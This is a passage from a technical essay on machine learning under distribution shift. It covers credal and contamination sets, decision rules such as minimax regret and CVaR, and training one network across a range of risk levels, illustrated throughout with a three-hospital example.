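An intervention is valid if no variable ends up causing itself, the expected outcome given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of the outcome given those causes stays within a finite range. For example, a new hospital may see older patients or use another scanner, but the causes of the disease must produce it at the same rate as before. The set of distributions that valid interventions produce can extend far beyond the training domains. In the paper's introductory example, the training domains have noise levels 10 and 20. Minimising the worst training risk gives a model that works between those levels, whereas a model that uses only the stable relation between the outcome and its direct causes works at every level. That relation is hard to find, and the paper's guarantee covers linear models and needs more training domains as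 the number of features grows.

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, start from several data sets from different sources and look for a set that contains the distribution of the next one. In what they call objectivist modelling, the learner fits a distribution Lᵢ to each data set, contaminates it by its own εᵢ, and takes all mixtures of the results:

K = Conv( ∪ᵢ { (1 − εᵢ)Lᵢ + εᵢR : R any distribution } )

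where Conv means "all mixtures of". If every εᵢ is 0, this reduces to the mixtures of the fitted distributions, and with a single data set it is plain contamination.

Their other objectivist method comes from the theory of belief functions, which assigns weight to groups of outcomes as well as to single ones. The learner takes the highest probability that any fitted distribution gives to each outcome, divides these by the largest of them, and uses the results as upper limits on the outcomes' probabilities. In their example with four data sets, the highest probabilities for three outcomes are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the limits become 0.5, 1 and 0.75. The set therefore includes a distribution under which the second outcome is certain, although no fitted distribution gives it a probability above 0.8.

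In subjectivist modelling, the learner states a lowest acceptable probability for some events. Walley's *natural extension* works out what these limits imply for all other events, and the credal set, called the *core*, contains every distribution that respects them:

K = { P : P(A) ≥ P_low(A) for every event A }

Caprio and colleagues suggest using each outcome's smallest non-zero frequency across the data sets as the lower limit on its probability. In their example, one data set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and another of six 5s and two 6s. The lower limits are 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. They ignore zeros so that an outcome seen in only one data set doesn't get a lower limit of 0. Oddly, the resulting credal set excludes the second data set's frequencies. That data set has no 4s, which is below the lower limit of 1/3, and 75% 5s, which is above the upper limit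 of 5/12 given by their formula for combined events. The credal set also gives the three observed values a total probability of 1, so a 7 has probability 0.

However the learner builds the set, Caprio and colleagues assume that it contains the next distribution. They list this assumption among their limitations and leave guaranteeing it to future work.

### Too small and too large

If the set is too small, the operator gets false reassurance. For example, capping patients like hospital C's at 30% gave f an upper risk of 0.25, but f's actual risk is 0.50 at a hospital where such patients make up 80%.

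A set that is too large gives correct but useless warnings. In the table above, both models have an upper risk of 1 at ε = 1, as would any other model that can be wrong. Caprio and colleagues' bounds on learning from credal sets also get looser as the set gets wider. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes a purchasing problem in which a radius of 1 allows every distribution over values between 0 and 1. At that radius, the decision that protects fully against the worst outcome passes the test whatever the data look like.

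Much of the research on the right radius deals with sampling error, which is a different problem from not knowing the next hospital. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes one standard radius, which comes from a limit theorem. If n cases fall into k categories, a relative-entropy ball of radius χ²/(2n) contains the true population with about 95% probability, where χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

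Suppose the engineer has equal numbers of patients from the three hospitals and uses this radius. The radius is about 0.030 with 100 patients in total and about 0.003 with 1,000. The mixture at which f and g tie is at a distance of about 0.0095. A learner who minimises the worst case would therefore choose g with 100 patients and f with 1,000, although the next hospital is equally unknown in both cases. This radius makes sense if future patients come from the same mixture as past ones. For a new hospital, it has to be larger, by an amount that the engineer can't estimate from the data.

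Even for sampling error, the set doesn't always have to contain the true distribution. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that making the reported worst case at least as high as the actual risk never takes a larger radius than containing the true distribution does. For example, suppose the engineer allows only mixtures with at least 20% of each hospital's patients. The highest share for hospital C is then 60%, and f's upper risk is 0.40. A hospital whose patients all resemble those of hospital A is outside this set, but f's risk there is 0.10, which is still below the upper risk. But the smaller radius depends on the loss and the available decisions, so an engineer can't reuse it for another task.

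Two other recent proposals adjust the set to what the learner knows. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the radius vary with current conditions. It fits the radius to a high quantile of forecast errors, and a separate penalty on size keeps it from growing too large. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that collecting more samples may do little to shrink a Wasserstein ball. A learner with a causal model can get a tighter set by handling the model's independent noise terms one at a time. Both approaches still need past data or a causal model that applies to the new setting.

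### A tolerance that people can interpret

A contamination level ε is easier to interpret than a relative-entropy radius. Few doctors could say whether a radius of 0.003 suits their clinic, but an ε of 0.10 simply means that up to one case in ten may come from an unknown source. Chen and colleagues build on this advantage, but they first have to deal with unbounded losses. An error in a house price, for example, has no upper limit, so the largest possible loss is infinite. Every model's upper risk is then also infinite for any ε above zero.

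They solve this by confining the contamination to a *bulk set*, a region that holds most of the training distribution. They fit the region's shape, such as an ellipsoid, on one part of the data and use the other part to set its size. This second part needs at least 738 cases to give 95% confidence that the region holds at least 95% of the distribution. The training objective is the formula above, with the average and the largest loss both taken inside the region. A separate term in their guarantee covers what lies outside. The guarantee depends on the true share of contamination, which nobody can learn from the training data, so they treat ε as a budget and choose it on validation data.

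They tested the method on three tasks. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, they replaced 0%, 10% or 20% of the test cases with surges in demand. Their method gave the best trade-off between average cost and variability when there were surges, but a large ε made it too cautious when there were none. It took 1.3 seconds per run, compared with 23.5 for a Wasserstein method designed to resist outliers.

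The second task was to predict house prices in the west of California from data on the east, leaving out a band in between. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best competing method, a Wasserstein method, and $127,000 for ERM. Chen and colleagues chose ε by holding out parts of the eastern region in turn. This is a reasonable way to approximate the shift from east to west, but it assumes that differences within the east resemble those between east and west.

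The third task, detecting toxic comments online, is closest to the hospital example because the data come in known groups. Their set combines mixtures of the groups with contamination, so the upper risk is

(1 − ε) · (risk in the worst group) + ε · (largest loss in the bulk set)

The first term covers new proportions of known groups, and the second covers problems that the grouping misses.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
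|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Worst group only (GroupDRO) | 77.0% | 45.6% |
| Worst group plus contamination | 82.8% | 51.6% |

Adding contamination improved both average and worst-group accuracy over GroupDRO, so a larger set doesn't have to lower average accuracy. But a worst-group accuracy of 51.6% is not useful protection, because random guessing would get about 50% in every group. Chen and colleagues chose a simple linear classifier to compare training objectives rather than to get the best possible accuracy.

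### When the test domain is outside the set

A coloured-digit test from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows what happens when the candidate set leaves out the test distribution. The task is to tell handwritten digits from 0 to 4 (label 0) from those from 5 to 9 (label 1). A random 25% of the labels are flipped, so a model that relies on shape alone can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and each domain is named for how often the rule "red means 0, green means 1" is wrong. The learner trains on domains 0.1 and 0.2, where the rule is wrong 10% and 20% of the time, and is tested on domain 0.9, where it is wrong 90% of the time.

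No mixture of the training domains can contain the test domain. If a share w of the cases comes from domain 0.1 and the rest from domain 0.2, the colour rule's error rate is

0.1w + 0.2(1 − w)

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The shape rule has an error rate of 0.25 everywhere. So the colour rule is better under *every* distribution in the credal set, and a learner who keeps the whole set open has no more reason to choose shape than one who commits to a single mixture.

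Singh and colleagues report this result themselves. Their algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), reached only 28.4% at λ = 1, about the same as ERM. They then added the variance of the training risks to the objective:

CVaR_λ(risks) + λ · Variance(risks)

The variance penalty comes from V-REx, a precise method proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. The table gives test accuracy for models that started from random weights and for models first trained with ordinary ERM.

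| Method | Random start | ERM first |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| IRO | 28.4% | 27.4% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| IRO with variance penalty | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| λ drawn uniformly, with variance penalty | 68.4% | 64.6% |
| ERM on digits without colour | 73.5% | 73.5% |

With the better start for each, IRO with the penalty reached 71.4% and V-REx 71.6%, which is a tie given the spread between runs. IRO did have an advantage from a random start. But the penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement over 28.4%, and it works about as well without imprecision. (In a different version of the test, with ten training domains, some of them already have the colours reversed.)

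The penalty helps because the colour rule's risks differ between the training domains, 0.1 and 0.2, while the shape rule's are equal. But the variance of 0.1 and 0.2 is only 0.0025. A learner comparing the colour rule's worst-case risk of 0.20 with the shape rule's 0.25 would therefore switch to shape only if the variance had a weight above 20. In the printed formula its weight is λ, which is at most 1, so the experiment probably used some further scaling.

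Behind the penalty is the assumption that the next domain may differ from the training domains in the same direction as they differ from each other, but by more. In V-REx's companion method, this takes the form of mixtures with negative weights. Here the test domain is exactly

P₀.₉ = 8 · P₀.₂ − 7 · P₀.₁

since 8 · 0.2 − 7 · 0.1 = 0.9. Such combinations aren't always genuine distributions. If a kind of patient makes up 5% of hospital A and 20% of hospital B, then 2 · P_A − P_B gives it a probability of −10%. The assumption also needs training domains that differ in the relevant way. If both had been at 0.1, the colour rule would have had equal risks and no penalty.

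Other methods that look for stable relations can fail on similar data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour. In one of its examples, shape is wrong 10% of the time and colour is wrong 20% or 25% of the time. A practical form of invariant risk minimisation doesn't extrapolate well from this data to a domain where colour is reversed.

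The variance penalty can also do harm when some domains are harder than others. If the scans at hospital C are so blurred that no model could get below a risk of 0.30 there, a strong penalty pushes the risks at hospitals A and B up towards 0.30, even if a model could reach 0.10 at both without doing worse at C.

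## How can a model be chosen when the candidate distributions disagree?

A credal set can rule out some models and still leave more than one. In the hospital table, it rules out h but leaves f and g. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the choice among such undominated options as the hard part of deciding under uncertainty. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed many rules for making this choice, some of which return a shortlist and others a single model.

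### Rules that return a shortlist

*Maximality* drops a model only if another model has a lower risk under every distribution in the set. *E-admissibility* is stricter and keeps a model only if it has the lowest risk under at least one distribution. Both rules keep f and g, because one has the lowest risk when hospital C's share is below 40% and the other does when it is above 40%.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) points out that the rules always agree when there are only two models to choose from. With a third model, they can disagree. Suppose the engineer also has a model j with risks of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.35. It does better than g when the share of hospital C is below 29% and better than f when the share is above 42%. Neither f nor g beats j at every share, so j is maximal. But at every share at least one of them beats it, so j is not E-admissible.

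An operator who can randomise has a good reason to drop j. Using f for a random 15% of patients and g for the rest gives risks of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.345, which are lower than j's at all three hospitals. No random mixture can have lower risk than an E-admissible model at all three, which Troffaes counts as an advantage of the stricter rule. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, found a set of axioms for each rule that only that rule satisfies, so anyone who prefers one rule can see which axioms they are accepting.

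Another rule, *interval dominance*, takes less computation. It uses only each model's range of risk and drops a model if its lowest risk is above another model's highest. For 100 models, it requires computing 200 upper and lower expectations, while maximality requires 9,900. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter, because it never drops a model that the other two rules would keep.

Sensibly, learning more about the next hospital never makes a shortlist longer. But when two models remain, the operator still has to choose one, and these rules don't help with that.

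### Rules that return one model

The best-known rules replace each model's range of risks by a single number and pick the model with the lowest.

| Rule | Number to minimise | f | g | h | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax risk | Highest risk | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | g |
| Minimin risk | Lowest risk | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | f |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Mean of highest and lowest | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.375 | g |
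| Minimax regret | Highest regret | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | g |

The Hurwicz rule gives weight β to a model's highest risk and 1 − β to its lowest. Model f scores 0.10 + 0.50β, so the rule picks f when β is below 0.4 and g when β is above 0.4. β affects the choice in the same way as the share of hospital C did before, but it describes the operator's pessimism, not the patients.

The *regret* of a model at a hospital is its risk minus the lowest risk that any available model achieves there. The lowest risks at hospitals A, B and C are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30. Model f has no regret at A and B but a regret of 0.30 at C, while g has 0.20 at each of A and B and none at C.

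Minimax risk and minimax regret both select g here, but they often disagree. If f had a risk of 0.45 at hospital C instead of 0.60, its highest regret would fall to 0.15 and minimax regret would select f, while minimax risk would still select g. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls minimax risk intentionally ultra-conservative and favours minimax regret for choosing treatments, because a low maximum regret means that the decision is close to the best one whatever the truth is. Regret also allows for a hospital where the scans are so poor that every model does badly.

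However, regret depends on which other models are available. The improved f ranks ahead of g under the regret rule, but adding a model with risks of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.20 reverses their order. The new model lowers the best achievable risk at hospital C to 0.20, which raises f's highest regret to 0.25 and leaves g's at 0.20. Nobody would install the new model, since its own highest regret is 0.60, but an engineer could change the doctor's choice by adding it to the list.

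The value of further information also depends on the decision rule. Suppose the doctor could learn the local share of patients like those of hospital C before choosing. This information has no value to a doctor who minimises the highest risk, because that risk is 0.30 with or without it. For a doctor who minimises the highest regret, it reduces that regret from 0.20 to zero. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) includes the decision rule in its definition of the value of information, and adds that shortlist rules give no single value without a way to choose from the shortlist.

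### Conditional value at risk

Minimax risk uses only the single worst hospital, while CVaR averages the worst 1 − λ share of them. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR also equals

CVaR_λ(R) = min over s of { s + c · Σᵢ max(Rᵢ − s, 0) }, with c = 1 / (d(1 − λ))

where R₁, …, R_d are the risks at the d hospitals. To see why, recall that CVaR is the highest weighted average of the risks when no hospital's weight exceeds c. For any threshold s and any such weights,

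Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ = s + Σᵢ wᵢ(Rᵢ − s) ≤ s + c · Σᵢ max(Rᵢ − s, 0)

The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the remaining weights to c cannot lower the sum. So the right-hand side is never below CVaR. It equals CVaR when s is the risk at which the worst share ends, because the highest average comes from putting weight c on every hospital with risk above s, nothing on those below, and the remaining weight on those exactly at s.

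For f, the best threshold is s = 0.10 as long as λ is at most 2/3, which gives

CVaR_λ(f) = 0.10 + 0.50 / (3(1 − λ))

Model g scores 0.30 at every λ. The two are equal when 0.50 / (3(1 − λ)) = 0.20, which means λ = 1/6.

| λ | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.267 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.433 | 0.600 |
| g | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| h | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.375 | 0.383 | 0.400 |

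An operator therefore gets f when λ is below 1/6 and g when it is above. With only three hospitals, five-sixths of the range of λ gives the same model, g.

The threshold form also makes training easier, because the learner can adjust s along with the model as one more parameter. *Non-Smooth Weakly-Convex Finite-sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2023) uses it for grouped data, so the learner doesn't have to keep a separate list of group weights within their limits.

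The CVaR formula in Singh and colleagues' 2024 paper contains a slip. The standard definition combines the risk at the threshold with the mean of the risks strictly above it. The paper prints "≥" instead of ">", so the mean includes the risk at the threshold too. Taken literally, the formula gives f a score of 0.24 at λ = 1/2, which can't be the mean of its worst half because it is lower than f's plain average.

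### Coherent risk measures and free weights

CVaR belongs to a family that Artzner and colleagues named *coherent risk measures* in 1999. Such a measure turns a risk profile into a score and meets four conditions:

- A model whose risk is at least as high as another's at every hospital gets at least as high a score.
- Adding the same amount to every risk adds that amount to the score.
- Multiplying every risk by a positive number multiplies the score by it.
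- The score for the sum of two risk profiles is no higher than the sum of their scores.

These conditions exclude some natural-looking rules. One such rule scores each model by its median risk across the hospitals. Two models with risk profiles (0, 0, 0.90) and (0, 0.90, 0) both get a perfect score of 0. Tossing a coin for each patient to decide which model to use gives the profile (0, 0.45, 0.45), whose median is 0.45, so the mixture scores much worse than either model alone. The variance penalty that helped with the coloured digits breaks the first condition. With a weight of 20 on the variance, a model with risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.30 scores 0.34, worse than g's 0.30, although it does better than g at two hospitals and equally well at the third.

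For a finite list of hospitals, a score is coherent exactly when it is the upper expectation over some credal set of mixtures. Choosing a coherent score therefore means choosing a credal set and guarding against the worst mixture in it.

Singh and colleagues rejected free weights on the hospitals because they would let a doctor who likes f improve its score without any change in the model or the local patients. For example, putting 45% on hospital A, 45% on B and 10% on C would lower f's score to 0.15. CVaR prevents this because it never gives a score below the plain average.

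But this protection also prevents doctors from using what they know about their patients. Suppose a fourth model has risks of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.50. A doctor whose patients all resemble those of hospital A should want it, but no λ selects it, because f has a lower average risk and g has a lower worst-case risk. A doctor with good patient records could therefore reasonably prefer free weights, although they are a bad idea for a doctor who is guessing.

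### Is worst-case training already a precise choice?

Singh and colleagues count worst-case training as precise because, according to their appendix, every way of combining the risks in a risk profile is a weighted average, which amounts to picking one distribution from the credal set.

That statement needs a qualification, because the theorem behind it concerns linear functions and the maximum is not linear. For example, f and its mirror image, a model with risks of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10, both have a worst risk of 0.60, but the average of their risk profiles, (0.35, 0.10, 0.35), has a worst risk of 0.35. With fixed weights, the score of the average profile would equal the average of the two scores, so no fixed weights can reproduce the worst-case score.

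Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give better support for the claim in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They prove that when the loss is convex, the model with the lowest worst-case risk also minimises the average loss under one fixed distribution in the set. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) does something similar in practice, searching for group weights with which ordinary weighted training gives the lowest worst-group loss. In such cases, someone who sees only the finished model can't tell whether its maker was cautious or believed in that distribution. The same is true of g, because a learner certain that half of the next hospital's patients resemble those of hospital C would also choose it.

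Without convexity the equivalence can fail. Troffaes has an example with a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. Three of the available bets are:

- 4 if tails, nothing if heads
- 3 if heads, 2 if tails
- 2.35 either way

The lowest expected payoffs are 1.20, 2.28 and 2.35, so a cautious person takes the sure 2.35. But this is not the best bet at any probability of heads, because the first bet is better up to 40% and the second from 40% upwards. Someone who takes the sure payment is therefore not acting on any distribution in the set. The example depends on not being able to randomise, because choosing the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80% would guarantee an expected payoff of 2.40. The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues doesn't cover neural networks, the models that most engineers train today, because their loss is not convex in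 their weights.

So a worst-case learner doesn't always pick a distribution. But the practical complaint still holds, because the learner produces only a single model. A doctor at a hospital like A who receives g gets a risk of 0.30 where f would have given 0.10, and cannot undo the engineer's caution.

The same complaint applies to imprecise learning once the doctor sets λ. Whether the doctor picks 0.1 or 0.5, the software then uses a single model, f or g, and that choice trades the patients of hospital A against those of hospital C. Imprecise learning postpones the choice but can't remove it. The engineer has also already made part of it by offering a scale that leaves out some models.

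Advocates can reply that imprecise learning was always meant to change who chooses and when. A doctor who knows that only 10% of local patients resemble those of hospital C can choose f, which gives a risk of 0.15, half that of g. This is a good reply, but it supports any method that postpones the choice. An engineer who has three finished models could also send the doctor f and g along with the table.

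How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the training. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. Large networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so every group's training risk was close to zero and the choice of rule hardly mattered. On new photographs, average-case and worst-case training both reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group. The rules gave different results only when the researchers stopped the training early or penalised large weights.

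| Training, stopped early | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Average case (ERM) | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst case (group DRO) | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Few operators would need an adjustable setting here, since a 2.8-point drop in the average comes with a 63-point gain for the worst group. Postponing the choice is more useful when the gain and loss are closer in size, as they are between f and g.

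### Caution about outcomes and caution about probabilities

All the rules so far compare average risks at hospitals, but a model with an average risk of 0.10 may still be wrong about everyone in some small group of patients. The rule in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* works on individual cases instead, and guards against both high-loss outcomes and mistaken probabilities for those outcomes.

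For a patient x, the rule picks the action a that minimises

max over q in K_x of E_q[ max(cost(Y, a) − v, 0) ]

Here K_x is a credal set for this patient's condition Y, and v is a threshold below which costs don't count. The set contains every distribution that fits the conditions of similar patients in the training data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, so it is wide when there are few such patients. The learner sets v on held-out data so that a share of roughly 1 − λ of the costs exceeds it, which is again the threshold form of CVaR.

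The paper's triage simulation shows what each part does. Its costs are:

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

A hypothetical patient is either healthy or septic. The best estimate of the probability of sepsis is 5%, but anything from 0% to 20% is plausible, and the threshold is 7.

| Number to minimise | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
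|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at 5% | **1.0** | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Highest expected cost, 0–20% | **4.0** | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Expected excess over 7, at 5% | 0.65 | **0.35** | 0.95 |
| Highest expected excess over 7, 0–20% | 2.6 | 1.4 | **1.0** |

This patient is sent to intensive care only when the credal set and the threshold are used together, because the credal set alone still allows a severe outcome if it is unlikely enough, and the threshold alone relies on the 5% figure being correct.

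In the simulation, a quarter of the septic patients looked almost healthy, and another subgroup with unusual symptoms had only about 6 cases in the training data. A network that minimised expected cost had a mean cost of 1.63 and a tail cost (the CVaR of its costs) of 10.2. The two-level rule cut the tail cost to 6.7 and raised the mean to 1.97. Sending everyone to intensive care would be worse on both measures, with a tail cost of 8 and a mean of about 5.8. The rule's performance also depended on the quality of the credal sets. With sets from an ensemble of ten networks, or with single probabilities, the same rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean cost.

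The advantage shrank with more data. With 30 cases from the rare subgroup, the tail cost was 7.4 for the ordinary network, 6.36 for the ensemble and 6.49 for the new method. A precise network trained on its worst losses also avoided catastrophic decisions, except when the training data contained no cases from this subgroup.

The paper also tests the method on medical images with increasing amounts of corruption. The method's tail loss was equal to or lower than that of the competing methods. The gap grew with the corruption under log-loss, which has no upper limit, but didn't grow much under the Brier score, which can't exceed 2. However, tail loss alone is a weak test, because a model that gives every class the same probability also does well on it despite its poor average loss.

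In a third experiment, a simulated car can take either an 8-step road, with a 27% chance of a crash, or a safe 26-step detour. The short road has the higher expected reward, 20.4 against 14. A planner that minimised CVaR with estimated probabilities took the short road as long as its data contained no crashes, because it estimated the chance of a crash as zero. The planner with credal sets took the detour however much data it had, and never crashed.

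The short road was dangerous in every version of this test, so a planner that always avoided it would have done equally well. With the same settings, the credal planner would avoid a perfectly safe short road even after 50 crash-free visits to each suspicious cell, because its upper limit for the chance of a crash would still be about 11% and it plans for the worst tenth of drives.

This method suits an operator who wants to choose λ late, because the credal sets and the threshold come after the network's training. Changing λ means choosing a new threshold from the same held-out data, without retraining the network. However, this changes how the software acts on the network's predictions and doesn't change what the network has learned about each hospital.

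## How is one model trained for a whole range of objectives?

An engineer with three finished models can send the doctor f, g and the table, but usually the models don't exist yet. Training a separate model for each level λ that a doctor might choose adds work with every level, and the levels in between still have no model. Singh and colleagues instead train one network for all levels, using imprecise risk optimisation (IRO). Two older methods, infinite task learning and loss-conditional training, do nearly the same thing and differ from IRO mainly in how they divide the training effort among the levels.

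### Making λ an input

An *augmented hypothesis* F(x, λ) takes λ as a second input next to the scan x. Once the doctor has set λ, what remains is an ordinary model. A minimal example predicts θ(λ) · x, with

θ(λ) = w₀ + w₁λ

The engineer trains w₀ and w₁, and the doctor sets λ. This model can only change its slope gradually, so it can't switch abruptly at λ = 1/6, where the best choice in the hospital table changes from f to g.

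Larger networks can depend on λ in more flexible ways. A *hypernetwork* is a second network that receives λ and outputs the weights of the first. This is expensive, because a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others needs a million weights. A *FiLM layer* (for feature-wise linear modulation) keeps the weights fixed and rescales each unit's output z:

z → γ(λ) · z + β(λ)

For 1,000 units, that takes only 2,000 numbers. Singh and colleagues use FiLM layers in networks with several layers, including the one for the coloured digits. In principle, such a layer could multiply the units that respond to colour by almost zero when λ is high and leave them unchanged when λ is low.

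The simplest option is to append λ to the input. *Loss-Conditional PINNs for Parametric PDE Families* (Lazareva and Tarakanov, 2026) compared this with FiLM on networks that solve differential equations. When λ was a physical constant in the equation, FiLM and a final round of more exact optimisation together cut the error about tenfold. When λ only set the weights of the terms in the loss, appending it was more stable. The λ in IRO also reweights losses, but this result may not carry over, because in those equations one solution satisfies all the loss terms at once, whereas no single model is best for all three hospitals.

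### What it means to be better at every λ

The score of an augmented hypothesis at level λ is the CVaR of its risks at the d hospitals:

s_λ(F) = CVaR_λ( R₁(F(·, λ)), …, R_d(F(·, λ)) )

Here λ selects both the model and the rule for scoring it. One augmented hypothesis *dominates* another if its score is no higher at any λ and lower at one or more. A hypothesis is *Pareto optimal* if nothing in the class dominates it. Economists and engineers usually apply this idea to a finite list of objectives. Singh and colleagues extend it to a continuum and call the result C-Pareto optimality.

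An F that returns f when λ is below 1/6 and g otherwise dominates both an F that always returns f and one that always returns g. It also dominates an F that switches from f to g at λ = 1/3, because that F still returns f between 1/6 and 1/3, where f scores between 0.30 and 0.35 and g scores 0.30.

Neither f nor g dominates the other as an ordinary model, but an augmented hypothesis can avoid the trade-off by using f at some levels and g at others. Singh and colleagues prove that if the class contains an F that is best at every level λ, then the Pareto optimal hypotheses are exactly those that are best at every λ. Any conflict between levels must therefore come from the network's limits, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

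### Averaging over λ with a fixed distribution

To train F with ordinary methods, the learner needs a single number to minimise. *Scalarisation* provides one by averaging the scores under some distribution Q over λ:

J_Q(F) = E_{λ∼Q}[ s_λ(F) ]

In *Infinite Task Learning in RKHSs*, Brault, Lambert and colleagues (2018) learn one function for a whole range of trade-offs between false alarms and misses. The relative seriousness of these errors is rarely fixed, so they wanted a physician to be able to choose the trade-off after training. They use a fixed Q to set how much each trade-off matters, and suggest making it uniform when there is no prior information.

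Joint training can also improve the individual models. On an artificial data set of two circles, Brault and colleagues trained a separate classifier with nearly all the weight on negative cases, and it recognised none of the positives. The joint classifier at the same setting recognised 15% of them, and both classified all the negatives correctly. In another test, the setting determined which quantile to predict, such as the value that 90% of outcomes stay below. Separately trained models can contradict each other, for example by placing the 80% quantile above the 90% one. A joint model with a penalty for such contradictions had significantly fewer of them on 11 of 20 data sets.

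Dosovitskiy and Djolonga brought the idea to deep networks in *You Only Train Once* (2020), under the name loss-conditional training. In image compression, for example, the loss has one term for image quality and one for file size, and users want different balances between them. The learner draws random weights for each training example and uses them both as an input to the network and as weights in the loss (Dosovitskiy, *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, 2020). After training, the user picks the balance by setting the network's input weights. Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) used the method for classification when one class is very rare. Their single model did better overall than several models trained with one setting each.

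Singh and colleagues object that all these methods are still precise, because the learner commits to one Q before training. A uniform Q reflects an opinion, as the neutral distributions over hospitals do, because what counts as uniform depends on whether the engineer labels the levels by λ or by the cap that λ puts on any one hospital's share. With three hospitals, spreading the training effort evenly over λ from 0 to 2/3, where the cap reaches 1, puts three quarters of it on levels below 1/2. Spreading it evenly over caps from 1/3 to 1 puts only half of it on those levels.

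This objection is sound, but it concerns only the training effort. Infinite task learning and loss-conditional training already let the doctor choose λ after training, which is what imprecise learning methods such as IRO are supposed to allow.

### Choosing Q anew at each step

A network learns in many small steps. At each step, the learner computes the *gradient* of the objective, the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An augmented hypothesis has one gradient v_λ for every level λ, so the learner averages them under Q and moves the weights opposite to that average. In the blog post *Imprecise Learning*, Singh explains that with a fixed Q, such as a uniform average, training might improve every objective for three steps and then, on the fourth, improve one while worsening another. The learner has no basis for making that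 trade without knowing which objective the user cares about.

For example, take a network with two weights and consider only two levels, the average case (λ = 0) and the worst case (λ = 1). Suppose their gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 1). Moving the weights by −ηv changes each objective by about −η times the dot product of v and that objective's gradient.

| Weight on average case, worst case | Averaged gradient v | Change in average-case objective | Change in worst-case objective |
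|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | (1, 0.5) | −3η | +0.5η |
| 5/17, 12/17 | (3/17, 12/17) | −0.53η | −0.53η |

With equal weights, the large average-case gradient determines most of the step, and the worst-case objective gets worse. The weights in the bottom row make the averaged gradient as short as possible, and both objectives improve. If the average-case objective has weight a, the squared length is

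(4a − 1)² + (1 − a)²

which is smallest at a = 5/17. However, protecting the worst-case objective makes the step less productive. The mean of the two objectives falls by 1.25η with equal weights and by only 0.53η with the shortest combination.

The shortest average never worsens any objective, for a simple reason. Let v be the shortest vector that any Q can produce. Moving a small distance ε from v towards the gradient v_λ of some level gives another possible average, which can't be shorter than v. Its squared length is

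|v|² + 2ε · v·(v_λ − v) + ε² · |v_λ − v|²

For very small ε, the last term is negligible, so the middle term can't be negative. Therefore v·v_λ is at least |v|² for every λ, so a short step against v lowers every objective by at least about η|v|².

The rule comes from the *multiple-gradient descent algorithm*, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 for a finite list of objectives. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks that do several tasks at once, and tested it with between 2 and 40 tasks. For two gradients v₁ and v₂, they give the weight on v₁ as

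a = (v₂ − v₁)·v₂ / |v₁ − v₂|²

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example this is 5/17. With more tasks, they find the weights by repeatedly shifting weight towards one task at a time.

Singh and colleagues extend the rule to all λ between 0 and 1. They can't compute infinitely many gradients, so they restrict Q to the Beta distributions, a family with two parameters, and work with samples:

1. Start with a uniform Q, which is the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1.
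2. Draw m values λ₁, …, λ_m from Q. For each one, run the network at that level on data from every hospital, and compute the score and its gradient.
3. Adjust the two parameters of Q to make the averaged gradient shorter:

 Q_t = argmin over Q of | (1/m) · Σⱼ v_{λⱼ} |

4. Draw m′ new values from Q_t and average their gradients: v̂ = (1/m′) · Σₖ v_{λₖ}
5. Update the network's weights: w ← w − η · v̂
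6. Repeat until v̂ is very short. (The printed algorithm has this inequality the wrong way round.)

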